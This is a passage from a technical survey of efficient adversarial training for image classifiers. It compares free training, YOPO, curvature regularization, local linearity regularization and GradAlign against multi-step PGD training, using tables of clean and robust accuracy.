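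With eight repetitions, free training on CIFAR-10 reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Its robust accuracy was one point higher than that of PGD-7 training, and it took 13 hours instead of 90. On CIFAR-100 it reached 62.1% clean and 25.9% robust accuracy, both two to three points higher than with PGD-7. Fewer repetitions made the networks less robust, and with two repetitions robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 33.9%.

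On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with the free method at 4/255 kept 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step attack, while one trained with PGD-2 kept 36.3%. But the free run took about 50 hours on four graphics processors, and the PGD-2 run took 174. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a developer can use the saved time to train a larger network. A ResNet-152 trained with the free method reached 36.0%, and by their timings it would have needed only about 120 hours.

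However, free training's large steps are a weakness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it reached 45.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but none at 16/255. On SVHN at 12/255, all five of their runs ended with a network that predicts the same class for every image. Repeating the step eight times did not prevent a collapse when each step was as long as the radius and the weights changed between steps. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses free training to produce robust models, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline with eight repetitions.

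### Searching through the first layer only

Zhang and colleagues cut the work differently. In their method, YOPO, most steps of the search go through only the first layer of the network. Let f₀ be that layer, z = f₀(x + δ) its output and J₀ its matrix of derivatives with respect to the pixels. The chain rule splits the gradient for the perturbation into two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell=J_0(x+\delta)^{\top}p,\qquad p=\nabla_z\,\ell$$

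Computing p requires a full pass through the network, but computing J₀ requires only the first layer. YOPO-m-n computes p, holds it fixed for n steps on δ, and does this m times. YOPO-5-3 therefore moves the perturbation 15 times with five full passes. It then updates the weights with the sum of the weight gradients from all five passes, whereas PGD uses only the last perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide 34-layer network:

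| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD-3 | 90.1% | 39.2% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 matches PGD-10 in less than a fifth of the time. In response, Shafahi and colleagues used free training on the same architecture, with ten repetitions and a larger batch, and also got 48.0%. Zhang and colleagues describe free training as essentially YOPO with n = 1, except that YOPO updates the weights only after the whole group of passes is finished.

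The drawback of freezing p is that it treats everything after the first layer as linear for the next n steps. If the first layer is a plain convolution, J₀ doesn't change with δ either, so the gradient is constant while p is frozen and n short steps amount to one step n times as long. In that case, YOPO's robustness comes from the number of full passes rather than from the steps between them. The results are consistent with this, since YOPO-5-3, with five full passes, is five points more robust than YOPO-3-5, with three, although both take 15 steps. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) proves that this kind of training converges under certain assumptions, treating the frozen gradients as approximations to the true ones.

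Much of the measured speed-up must also come from shorter schedules. Zhang and colleagues estimate that YOPO-5-3 needs around half as much computation per epoch as PGD training, yet the total time fell by a factor of 5.7. PGD benefits from short schedules too, as the 30-epoch runs of Andriushchenko and Flammarion show. They also got only 44.7% with YOPO-5-3 on a ResNet-18, slightly less than the 45.1% they got from a single step with a random start, which needs far fewer passes.

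A third way to save computation is to keep perturbations from one epoch to the next. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) takes this approach because a perturbation made for one state of the network often still works against later states. Each epoch continues the search from the previous one, so a few steps per epoch add up to a long search.

### What the strongest models use

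Multi-step training still dominates in practice, but the number of steps depends on the dataset. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls adversarial training the dominant defence and describes the leading methods on RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, as extensions of adversarial training. Some of these methods add training images generated by diffusion models, and others use the TRADES loss, which penalizes differences between the network's predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy.

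Ten steps are standard on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, three points above the previous record. They trained wide residual networks with ten PGD steps of 2/255, the TRADES loss, a running average of the weights and a smooth activation function. They trained their best model on 300 million artificial images. They estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. This is slightly less than the count of eleven passes suggests, presumably because the attack doesn't need gradients for the weights.

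Scale alone won't improve this recipe's results much further. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that their record took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images, about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰. They conclude that progress depends on more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. Their conclusion is also the best argument for continuing to look for substitutes for the ten-step search.

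On ImageNet at 4/255, the searches have become much shorter. In 2019 Qin and colleagues still used 30 steps for the adversarially trained network that served as their baseline, and it reached 39.7% robust accuracy. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists more recent models, none of which uses more than three steps:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
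|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 1 | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 1 | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 2 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 2 | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 3 | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 3 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 | 2 or 3 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The networks differ in size, design and length of training, so the list can't isolate the effect of an extra step, but it does show that two or three steps are enough to train very robust models at this radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found early evidence of this in 2020, when even plain FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at 4/255.

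In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the largest network in the list on about a billion images from the web and beat the previous record by 11.4 points. They saved computation by using small images as well as few steps. According to the training details they published with the model, it processed 12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, a seventh as many pixels as 224 by 224, and only about 45 million at 224 or 336. Ten steps instead of two would have taken almost four times as much computation.

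*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2025, reports a slightly higher accuracy, 71.5%, under AutoAttack on ImageNet and attributes it to larger models and more synthetic data.

Short searches are also used for very large models. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) describes using two PGD steps per iteration to make a 20-billion-parameter vision-language model more robust, partly to finish training in reasonable time. Each step was 2/255, so the search could move a pixel value by at most 4/255 from its starting point, although one run had a radius of 12/255. By the reasoning about step size above, such a search covers only a small part of the box.

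At least one competitive ImageNet model was trained without searching for adversarial examples. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tested public RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images with perturbations of up to 4/255. The Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had trained with a gradient penalty scored 53.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.6% for an adversarially trained ConvNeXt with a little over half as many parameters.

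## Penalizing the worst departure from linearity

Adversarial training with enough steps makes the loss nearly linear as a side effect. If this linearity makes the network robust, a developer could train for it directly and skip much of the search. Two methods from 2018 and 2019 take this approach without training on adversarial examples. Curvature regularization (CURE) penalizes curvature in the loss along one direction chosen in advance. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) searches the box for the point where the linear prediction has the largest error, and penalizes that error.

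### Curvature along one direction

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, began by measuring how training on adversarial examples changes the loss. They fine-tuned a normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Afterward, the eigenvalues of the Hessian H, estimated at 100 test images, were much smaller. Weak attacks had also become nearly as effective as strong ones. At a radius of 4/255, the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% accuracy under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20, while the original network kept 38.0% under FGSM and only 0.2% under PGD-20.

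In a ReLU network the outputs have no curvature at all except at the kinks, so an exact second derivative would miss most of the bending. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared the gradients at two points a finite distance h apart, along a direction z of unit length:

$$Hz\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}$$

They also derived why curvature should matter. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the answer changes, and that a quadratic function describes the loss well near the image. If κ is the largest (positive) curvature, the shortest successful perturbation r* satisfies

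$$\|r^*\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|\nabla\ell\|_2}{\kappa}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\kappa c}{\|\nabla\ell\|_2^2}}-1\right)$$

With a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, the bound is close to 1 when the loss is almost linear, and it falls to 0.5 at κ = 4 and 0.33 at κ = 12. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction, which was roughly true for the fine-tuned network. The average cosine between the two directions rose from 0.43 before fine-tuning to 0.90 after it. Two random directions would give about 0.02.

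This alignment makes a cheap penalty possible. To shrink every eigenvalue, a developer would have to average ‖Hz‖² over many random directions, with an extra backward pass for each. But only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to point towards them. CURE therefore uses a single direction, the one FGSM would take:

$$\ell(x)+\beta\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\ell(x)}{\|\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\ell(x)\|_2}$$

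The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. CURE's first term is the loss on the unaltered image. The method needs no search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to already trained networks for 20 epochs. By their count, the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack.

| Network, dataset and radius | CURE, clean | CURE, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
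|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.2% | 36.3% | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.1% | 41.4% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, 12/255 | 91.1% | 28.4% | 93% | 33% |

The attack was PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 and PGD-10 on SVHN, and the figures for adversarial training come from earlier papers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the results comparable, although CURE is four to seven points behind. They suggest that CURE misses higher-order effects or that they tuned it poorly. Gradient masking does not seem to have inflated the figures, since a 100-step attack lowered the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%.

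The CURE paper concludes that low curvature is a driving cause of robustness, not just a by-product of adversarial training. Its results are good evidence for this, because CURE's networks reached 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lower curvature from that of a lower slope. Shrinking the gradient everywhere also shrinks the difference between two gradients, so the penalty can lower the slope of the loss as well as its curvature.

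The efficiency claim is less well supported. Part of the saving comes from fine-tuning a trained network instead of training a new one, and in the paper's DeepFool run, 20 epochs of fine-tuning on adversarial examples also made a trained network more robust.

### The linearity error and its bound

CURE checks one direction at one distance, so the loss could still bend elsewhere in the box. Qin and colleagues removed this restriction. They write g(δ; x) for the gap between the true loss and its linear prediction at one perturbation, and γ(ε, x) for the largest such gap in the box:

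$$g(\delta;x)=\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|,\qquad \gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g(\delta;x)$$

The linearity error γ limits how much any permitted perturbation can change the loss. The proof takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|&=\big|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)+\big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big]\big|\\&\le|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)|+g(\delta;x)\;\le\;|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x)\end{aligned}$$

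The first line adds and subtracts the linear prediction. The second uses the triangle inequality, and then the fact that no gap in the box exceeds γ. The loss only needs to have a gradient at x.

If the predicted change and the linearity error are both small, then, no perturbation in the box can do much harm. LLR penalizes both:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|\Big]$$

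Here δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the gap is largest, and λ and μ are weights that the developer chooses. This objective doesn't quite match the bound, because it measures the predicted change at δ_LLR, whereas the predicted change is largest at the FGSM perturbation. The search also may not find the largest gap, so training can underestimate γ. A low value of the objective therefore suggests that the model is robust but doesn't guarantee it.

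In the one-pixel example, a perturbation δ changes the loss by 3·sin(πδ/ε). The slope at the image is 3π/ε, so the gap is |3·sin(πδ/ε) − 3πδ/ε|. The gap grows all the way to the edge of the box, where δ = ε and the sine is zero. The gap there is 3π, so γ ≈ 9.4.

The predicted change at the edge is also 9.4, so the bound there is 18.8, while the actual change in the loss is zero. At the peak, δ = ε/2, the bound is 14.1 and the loss rises by only 3. The bound is loose because the linear prediction and its error have opposite signs and largely cancel, while the triangle inequality adds their absolute values.

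The looseness does little harm in training. At δ = ε, where FGSM training has nothing to correct, the LLR penalty is large, and reducing it requires flattening the whole wave, including the harmful peak in the middle.

### The algorithm, line by line

For each batch, LLR training runs as follows.

1. Draw images with their labels and compute the average loss on the unaltered images. Also compute the gradient ∇ℓ(x) for each image, and keep a record of the computation.
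2. Give each image a random starting δ, uniform in the box.
3. Compute the gradient of the gap g(δ; x) with respect to δ.
4. Move δ in the direction that widens the gap, and clip it to the box. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has taken M steps.
5. Hold δ fixed and add up the objective: the clean loss, λ times the gap at δ, and μ times the size of the predicted change at δ.
6. Differentiate the objective with respect to the weights, update them and draw the next batch.

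The random start matters more here than in PGD. At δ = 0 the linear prediction is exact, so the gap is at its minimum of zero and a search starting from the original image would have no gradient to follow.

Qin and colleagues increased the radius gradually from zero early in training. For batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using the average and spread of the current batch, they used the statistics of the unaltered images in every term. Otherwise ℓ(x) and ℓ(x + δ) would come from slightly different functions, and the gap would include that difference.

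The search in step 3 needs only ordinary gradients. If s is +1 where the true loss lies above its linear prediction and −1 where it lies below, then

$$\nabla_\delta\,g(\delta;x)=s\,\big(\nabla\ell(x+\delta)-\nabla\ell(x)\big)$$

The gradient at the original image doesn't depend on δ, so it only needs to be computed once for the whole search. Each step then requires one forward-backward pass at x + δ, as in PGD.

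The weight update takes more computation. Both penalty terms contain the number δᵀ∇ₓℓ(x; θ), which depends on the weights through a gradient, so the update requires double backpropagation. One round is enough because both terms share this number.

Double backpropagation at the original image takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes, by Etmann's count of layer operations. The search adds M passes, and the loss at the final perturbed image adds one more. LLR with M steps therefore needs about M + 3 passes per batch, while PGD-K needs K + 1. By this rough estimate, two-step LLR takes as much computation as four-step adversarial training.

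### Whether two steps are enough

LLR saves computation only if a short search for the largest gap works better than a short search for the largest loss. In the sine example it does, because the gap is widest at the edge of the box, where a full-length step lands.

Qin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a Wide-ResNet-28-8. They compared the two adversarially trained networks of this width, which had collapsed, with two trained on only the clean loss and the linearity error, with μ set to zero. They used the heavy attack that tries every wrong class in turn.

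| Training | Search steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| LLR, μ = 0 | 1 | 93.0% | 1.6% |
| LLR, μ = 0 | 2 | 90.5% | 44.5% |

With two steps, LLR succeeded, while adversarial training failed completely. LLR's linearity errors on test images were similar to those of a network trained adversarially with 20 steps. With one step, LLR failed too, so a network can also learn to be curved in ways that too short a search misses. Penalizing non-linearity therefore still requires enough steps to find it.

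Andriushchenko and Flammarion dispute the comparison because their better-tuned PGD-2 training reached 48.4% where Qin and colleagues got 0%. They used a smaller network and a different attack, but the two kinds of attack differ by only about one point on a public CIFAR-10 challenge, so they consider LLR's deficit of roughly four points significant. Two-step LLR also needs about two more passes per batch than their training.

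LLR's two-step network had higher clean accuracy, classifying 90.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the tuned PGD-2 network. Part of the difference must come from the larger network, but the two results may also be different compromises between clean and robust accuracy. The experiment shows that LLR tolerates a crude search much better than adversarial training does, but it doesn't rule out two-step adversarial training at this radius.

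### When the linearity error suffices by itself

The two-step LLR network became robust even though its objective did not penalize the slope of the loss. This is surprising at first, because a loss can be perfectly linear and still rise steeply. Qin and colleagues give a reason why training without this penalty can work with cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss that these networks use.

Cross-entropy is a curved function of the network's outputs. If a perturbation moves the outputs enough to shift the probabilities, the loss generally bends, and the bend adds to γ. A small γ therefore means that the outputs hardly move in any way that matters, which also keeps the slope small. To make this precise, Qin and colleagues write

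$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta+e(\delta),\qquad G=J^{\top}H_\nu J$$

J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels, H_ν is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and e(δ) is whatever the formula leaves out. The matrix G, known as the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, describes how the loss would bend if the outputs changed linearly with the pixels. Its contribution is never negative, because cross-entropy curves upward in every direction. If p is the probability of the correct class, the predicted change satisfies

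$$|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x)+|e(\delta)|\big)}$$

For an image with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, and with e(δ) negligible, the predicted change in the loss is at most 0.47. Adding γ means the loss rises by at most 0.57, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 0.508 and the classification can't change. Multi-step training also produced a linearity error of about 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

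The factor 1/p limits the argument. When the network is confidently wrong, cross-entropy is almost linear in the outputs, so γ can be tiny while the slope stays large. A more serious limit is that the argument needs e(δ) to be small, which roughly requires the outputs to be close to linear throughout the box. No term in the objective measures this directly, and the condition would clearly fail in the sine example.

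In experiments, the error term worked well alone on CIFAR-10, but adding the slope term made the model considerably more robust on ImageNet. The slope term raised the robust accuracy of the fully trained Wide-ResNet-28-8 from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 4/255, it raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%. It also raised clean accuracy slightly on both datasets.

### Results against multi-step training

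The main ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-152. Qin and colleagues compared LLR with adversarial training and with a "denoising" network, which is also trained on adversarial examples but has extra layers that smooth its internal features. At 4/255 they trained all three themselves, and at 16/255 they took the two baselines from the literature.

| Radius | Training | Search steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
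|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial, denoising network | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial, denoising network | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

The result at 4/255 was a record at the time. Qin and colleagues tested on only the first 1,000 test images, so each robust accuracy has a margin of error of about three points either way, too small to explain the 7.3-point lead. But they report only one network per method, and they did not run their strongest attack on ImageNet because trying 1,000 target classes per image would have taken days on 50 graphics processors.

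At 16/255, LLR gained no robustness and lost 13 to 16 points of clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues doubt that robustness means much at this radius. In one photograph of a bobsled, their attack removed the kerb beside the sled and added faint objects to the white background. Their training settings may also have contributed to the poor result. They report increasing the radius to 16/255 over 90 epochs but training for only 55. If both figures are right and the radius grew at a constant rate, the network never trained on perturbations much larger than 10/255.

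For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they trained most networks with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU, because the theory behind LLR assumes a smooth loss. They also trained some baselines with ReLU. The results for their largest network, a Wide-ResNet-40-8, were:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | ReLU | 85.58% | 46.89% |
| Adversarial | Softplus | 85.27% | 49.79% |
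| TRADES | ReLU | 86.25% | 50.84% |
| TRADES | Softplus | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| CURE | Softplus | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| LLR | Softplus | 86.28% | 52.81% |

LLR leads adversarial training by 3.0 points when both use softplus, although adversarial training scored higher under a weaker attack. Switching from ReLU to softplus raised adversarial training's score by 2.9 points, so about half of LLR's advantage over an adversarially trained ReLU network comes from the change of activation. TRADES gained no robustness from the switch. The wider network published by the developers of TRADES scored 52.58% under the same attack. LLR's lead over that network is well within the margin of error, and Qin and colleagues claim only to match the best CIFAR-10 results.

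Smooth activations can improve robustness without a linearity penalty. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines as training continues. Qin and colleagues list no LLR network with ReLU, so their results don't show how much LLR depends on softplus. It may depend on it, because gradient penalties, which also rely on double backpropagation, perform poorly on ReLU networks at ImageNet scale.

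### The fivefold speed-up

Qin and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks on 128 TPUv3 cores, Google's processors for machine learning. LLR took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36, so they claim that LLR is five times faster. Two-step LLR needs about 5 passes and PGD-30 needs 31, which is a similar ratio.

LLR trains faster than adversarial training with a 30-step search, but the speed-up depends on that number of steps. At the measured rate per pass, adversarial training with five steps would also have taken about 7 hours, though Qin and colleagues did not train such a network on ImageNet. Thirty steps was a reasonable choice in 2019, but a developer using one of the later ImageNet recipes with one to three steps would save no time by switching to LLR.

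On CIFAR-10 the advantage in computation disappears. The two-step network with 44.5% robust accuracy was a side experiment. For their main results, Qin and colleagues used 10 search steps with the Wide-ResNet-28-8 and 15 with the Wide-ResNet-40-8, or about 13 and 18 passes per batch, compared with 11 for PGD-10. They report no training times for CIFAR-10.

This explains why Andriushchenko and Flammarion could judge that LLR and PGD training take comparable amounts of computation, a year after Qin and colleagues had reported a fivefold reduction. LLR adds double backpropagation to an iterative search, so it takes less computation than PGD training only when its search is at least three steps shorter. On ImageNet at 4/255, against a 30-step baseline, LLR's search could easily be that much shorter.

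LLR's higher accuracy on ImageNet is harder to attribute to the baseline's number of steps than its speed is. Using fewer steps would have closed the gap in training time, but there is no obvious reason why it would have made the baseline seven points more robust.

### Later replications

In later re-runs, both methods fell short of multi-step training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with each method and tested the networks with AutoAttack.

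| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR (random δ) | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| PGD-10 | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

LLR is 4.8 points behind PGD-10 at the smaller radius and 7.9 points behind at the larger one. Its clean accuracy is also lower at both radii, and at 16/255 it has a standard deviation of almost ten points across runs.

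These figures are not a fair test of LLR, whose central idea was to penalize the worst departure from linearity. To avoid the slow search for γ, Abad Rocamora and colleagues picked a random δ for each image and penalized the squared gap there, so their replication tests an average departure instead. The measurements behind CURE suggest that this penalty would usually miss the worst bending, because the loss curves strongly in only a few directions and a random perturbation points mostly away from them.

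Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that CURE's published 36.3% is far below the 45.1% they got from single-step adversarial training with a random start. They also re-ran CURE more faithfully, but as a penalty added to FGSM training, measuring the change in the gradient over the full FGSM step. This combination did not collapse, and under a 50-step attack it reached 47.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255. PGD-10 reached 50.0% and 33.2%, while FGSM without a penalty ended at zero at both perturbation sizes. On this evidence, a curvature penalty is more useful for stabilizing single-step adversarial training than for replacing adversarial examples.

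*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also derives a penalty from the linearity error to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and it combines this penalty with a scaled step size for the attack.

LLR in its original form has still not been tested under equal conditions. The 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao tests more than twenty fast methods with the same network and training schedule, but includes neither LLR nor CURE.

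## Penalties that need no search: GradAlign, ELLE and related methods

LLR trains without adversarial examples, so it has to search for the worst point to penalize. GradAlign and ELLE keep FGSM's adversarial examples and add a penalty only to keep the loss linear enough for the single step to work. A much cruder penalty is enough for this. It compares the loss, or its gradient, at one or a few random points in the box.

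### Comparing two gradients

In the FGSM run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, gradient alignment collapsed along with robustness. Their remedy, GradAlign, puts this measurement into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})+\lambda\big(1-\cos(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta))\big)\Big],\qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

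Here η is a random point in the box and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way, λ if they are perpendicular and 2λ if they are opposite. One training step runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient at each original image and keep a record of the computation.
2. Take the FGSM step from the signs of this gradient and hold the resulting perturbation fixed.
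3. Draw a random η for each image, compute the gradient at x + η and keep a record of this computation too.
4. Compute the cosine between the two gradients.
5. Add the penalty to the loss on the FGSM examples, differentiate the sum with respect to the weights and update them.

The cosine ignores the size of the gradients. Suppose an input has two pixels and the gradient at the image is (1, −0.5). If the gradient at the random point is (2, −1), the loss is twice as steep there and so isn't linear, but the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. This doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the signs and would pick the same corner of the box from either gradient. If the gradient at the random point is instead (1, 0.5), the sign for the second pixel has flipped, the cosine drops to 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4λ. When a pixel's gradient is very small, its sign can flip with almost no change in the cosine,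 but that pixel also has little effect on the loss.

GradAlign ignores the size of the gradient, so it can't make a network robust by itself. A loss that rises steeply in a constant direction incurs no penalty. For instance, the logistic regression that misclassified 99% of FGSM examples has a gradient alignment of 1. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined the penalty with the loss on unaltered images, robustness did not improve significantly. The network still has to train on FGSM examples to make the loss less steep, and GradAlign keeps those examples harmful enough to learn from.

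GradAlign needs no search, but it needs double backpropagation because both gradients in the cosine depend on the weights. By the same rough count as for LLR, the two gradients take four passes and generating the FGSM examples takes one more, compared with two passes for plain FGSM training. The measured slowdown was about a factor of three on average, slightly more than the 2.5 expected from this count. GradAlign avoids a much larger slowdown because the loss is a single number for each image. Etmann points out that penalizing the gradient of every output separately multiplies the work by the number of classes.

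### GradAlign's results

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared GradAlign with PGD-2 and PGD-10, using the same ResNet-18 and attack, with five seeds per setting. They trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, and measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. Plain FGSM training ended at or near zero robust accuracy in all four settings.

| Dataset and radius | FGSM + GradAlign | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
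|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 50.04 ± 0.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 28.88 ± 0.70% | 9.92 ± 14.00% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 42.08 ± 0.25% | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 52.08 ± 0.49% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 24.04 ± 0.31% | 14.30 ± 13.34% | 38.32 ± 0.38% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every run, with small standard deviations. On CIFAR-10 it came within 2.5 points of PGD-10 at the smaller radius and 4.4 at the larger one, with clean accuracy one to two points lower. Its results on SVHN were much weaker. It was 10 points behind PGD-10 at 8/255 and 14 behind at 12/255, where its 24% is not far above the 18.5% that a network gets by always predicting the most common digit.

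Training with the penalty also did not collapse in unusually long runs of up to 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255, or at the unusually large radii of 24/255 and 32/255. But at 32/255 the networks correctly classified only 23% of unaltered images and 13% of attacked ones, compared with 10% for random guessing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion treat this radius only as a sanity check.

Choosing λ was fairly easy on CIFAR-10. The GradAlign experiments used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255, and interpolated for other radii. At 16/255, all values between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. Some runs collapsed with smaller values, and robustness slowly declined with larger ones. The two main values were chosen using test images, which makes the results slightly optimistic, but the effect is probably small because such a wide range of values works.

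On ImageNet, FGSM training of a ResNet-50 did not collapse at radii of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign did not improve robust accuracy. Accuracy at these radii was 42.1%, 30.6% and 20.6% with FGSM alone and 41.4%, 30.5% and 20.3% with GradAlign, which took about three times as long to train. FGSM with a random start collapsed at 6/255, around the third epoch, although on CIFAR-10 a random start usually delays the collapse to larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the computing power to repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

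CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern. At radii up to 6/255, where FGSM training doesn't collapse, all the methods compared were about equally robust. GradAlign therefore preserves the robustness that FGSM training would have reached without a collapse, but doesn't add to it.

### Does the direction of the gradient matter more than its size?

Other penalties can also stop gradients from changing abruptly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried both CURE and a gradient-norm penalty with FGSM training on CIFAR-10, tuning the strength of each.

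| Penalty added to FGSM | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient | 77.47% | 46.69 ± 1.27% | 56.44% | 13.64 ± 11.2% |
| CURE | 80.20% | 47.25 ± 0.21% | 62.39% | 25.38 ± 0.29% |
| GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 58.46% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |

At 8/255, GradAlign, CURE and the gradient-norm penalty all prevented the collapse and ended within a point of each other in robust accuracy, so robustness gives little reason to prefer one of them at this radius. At 16/255, results with the gradient-norm penalty varied widely between runs. CURE was stable, but its robust accuracy was 3.5 points lower than GradAlign's.

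CURE and GradAlign are closely related. If û and v̂ are the two gradients rescaled to length 1, then

$$1-\cos(u,v)=\tfrac12\,\|\hat u-\hat v\|_2^2$$

CURE penalizes the squared difference between the unscaled gradients, while GradAlign rescales them first. The only other difference is that CURE takes its second gradient at the FGSM point and GradAlign takes it at a random one. Moving GradAlign's second gradient to the FGSM point made no substantial difference, so the rescaling is the likely reason for GradAlign's higher robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also attribute the higher robustness to the fact that GradAlign's penalty doesn't depend on gradient size. But CURE's clean accuracy was almost four points higher at 16/255, so part of the gap may come from a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

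### Why not take a second step instead?

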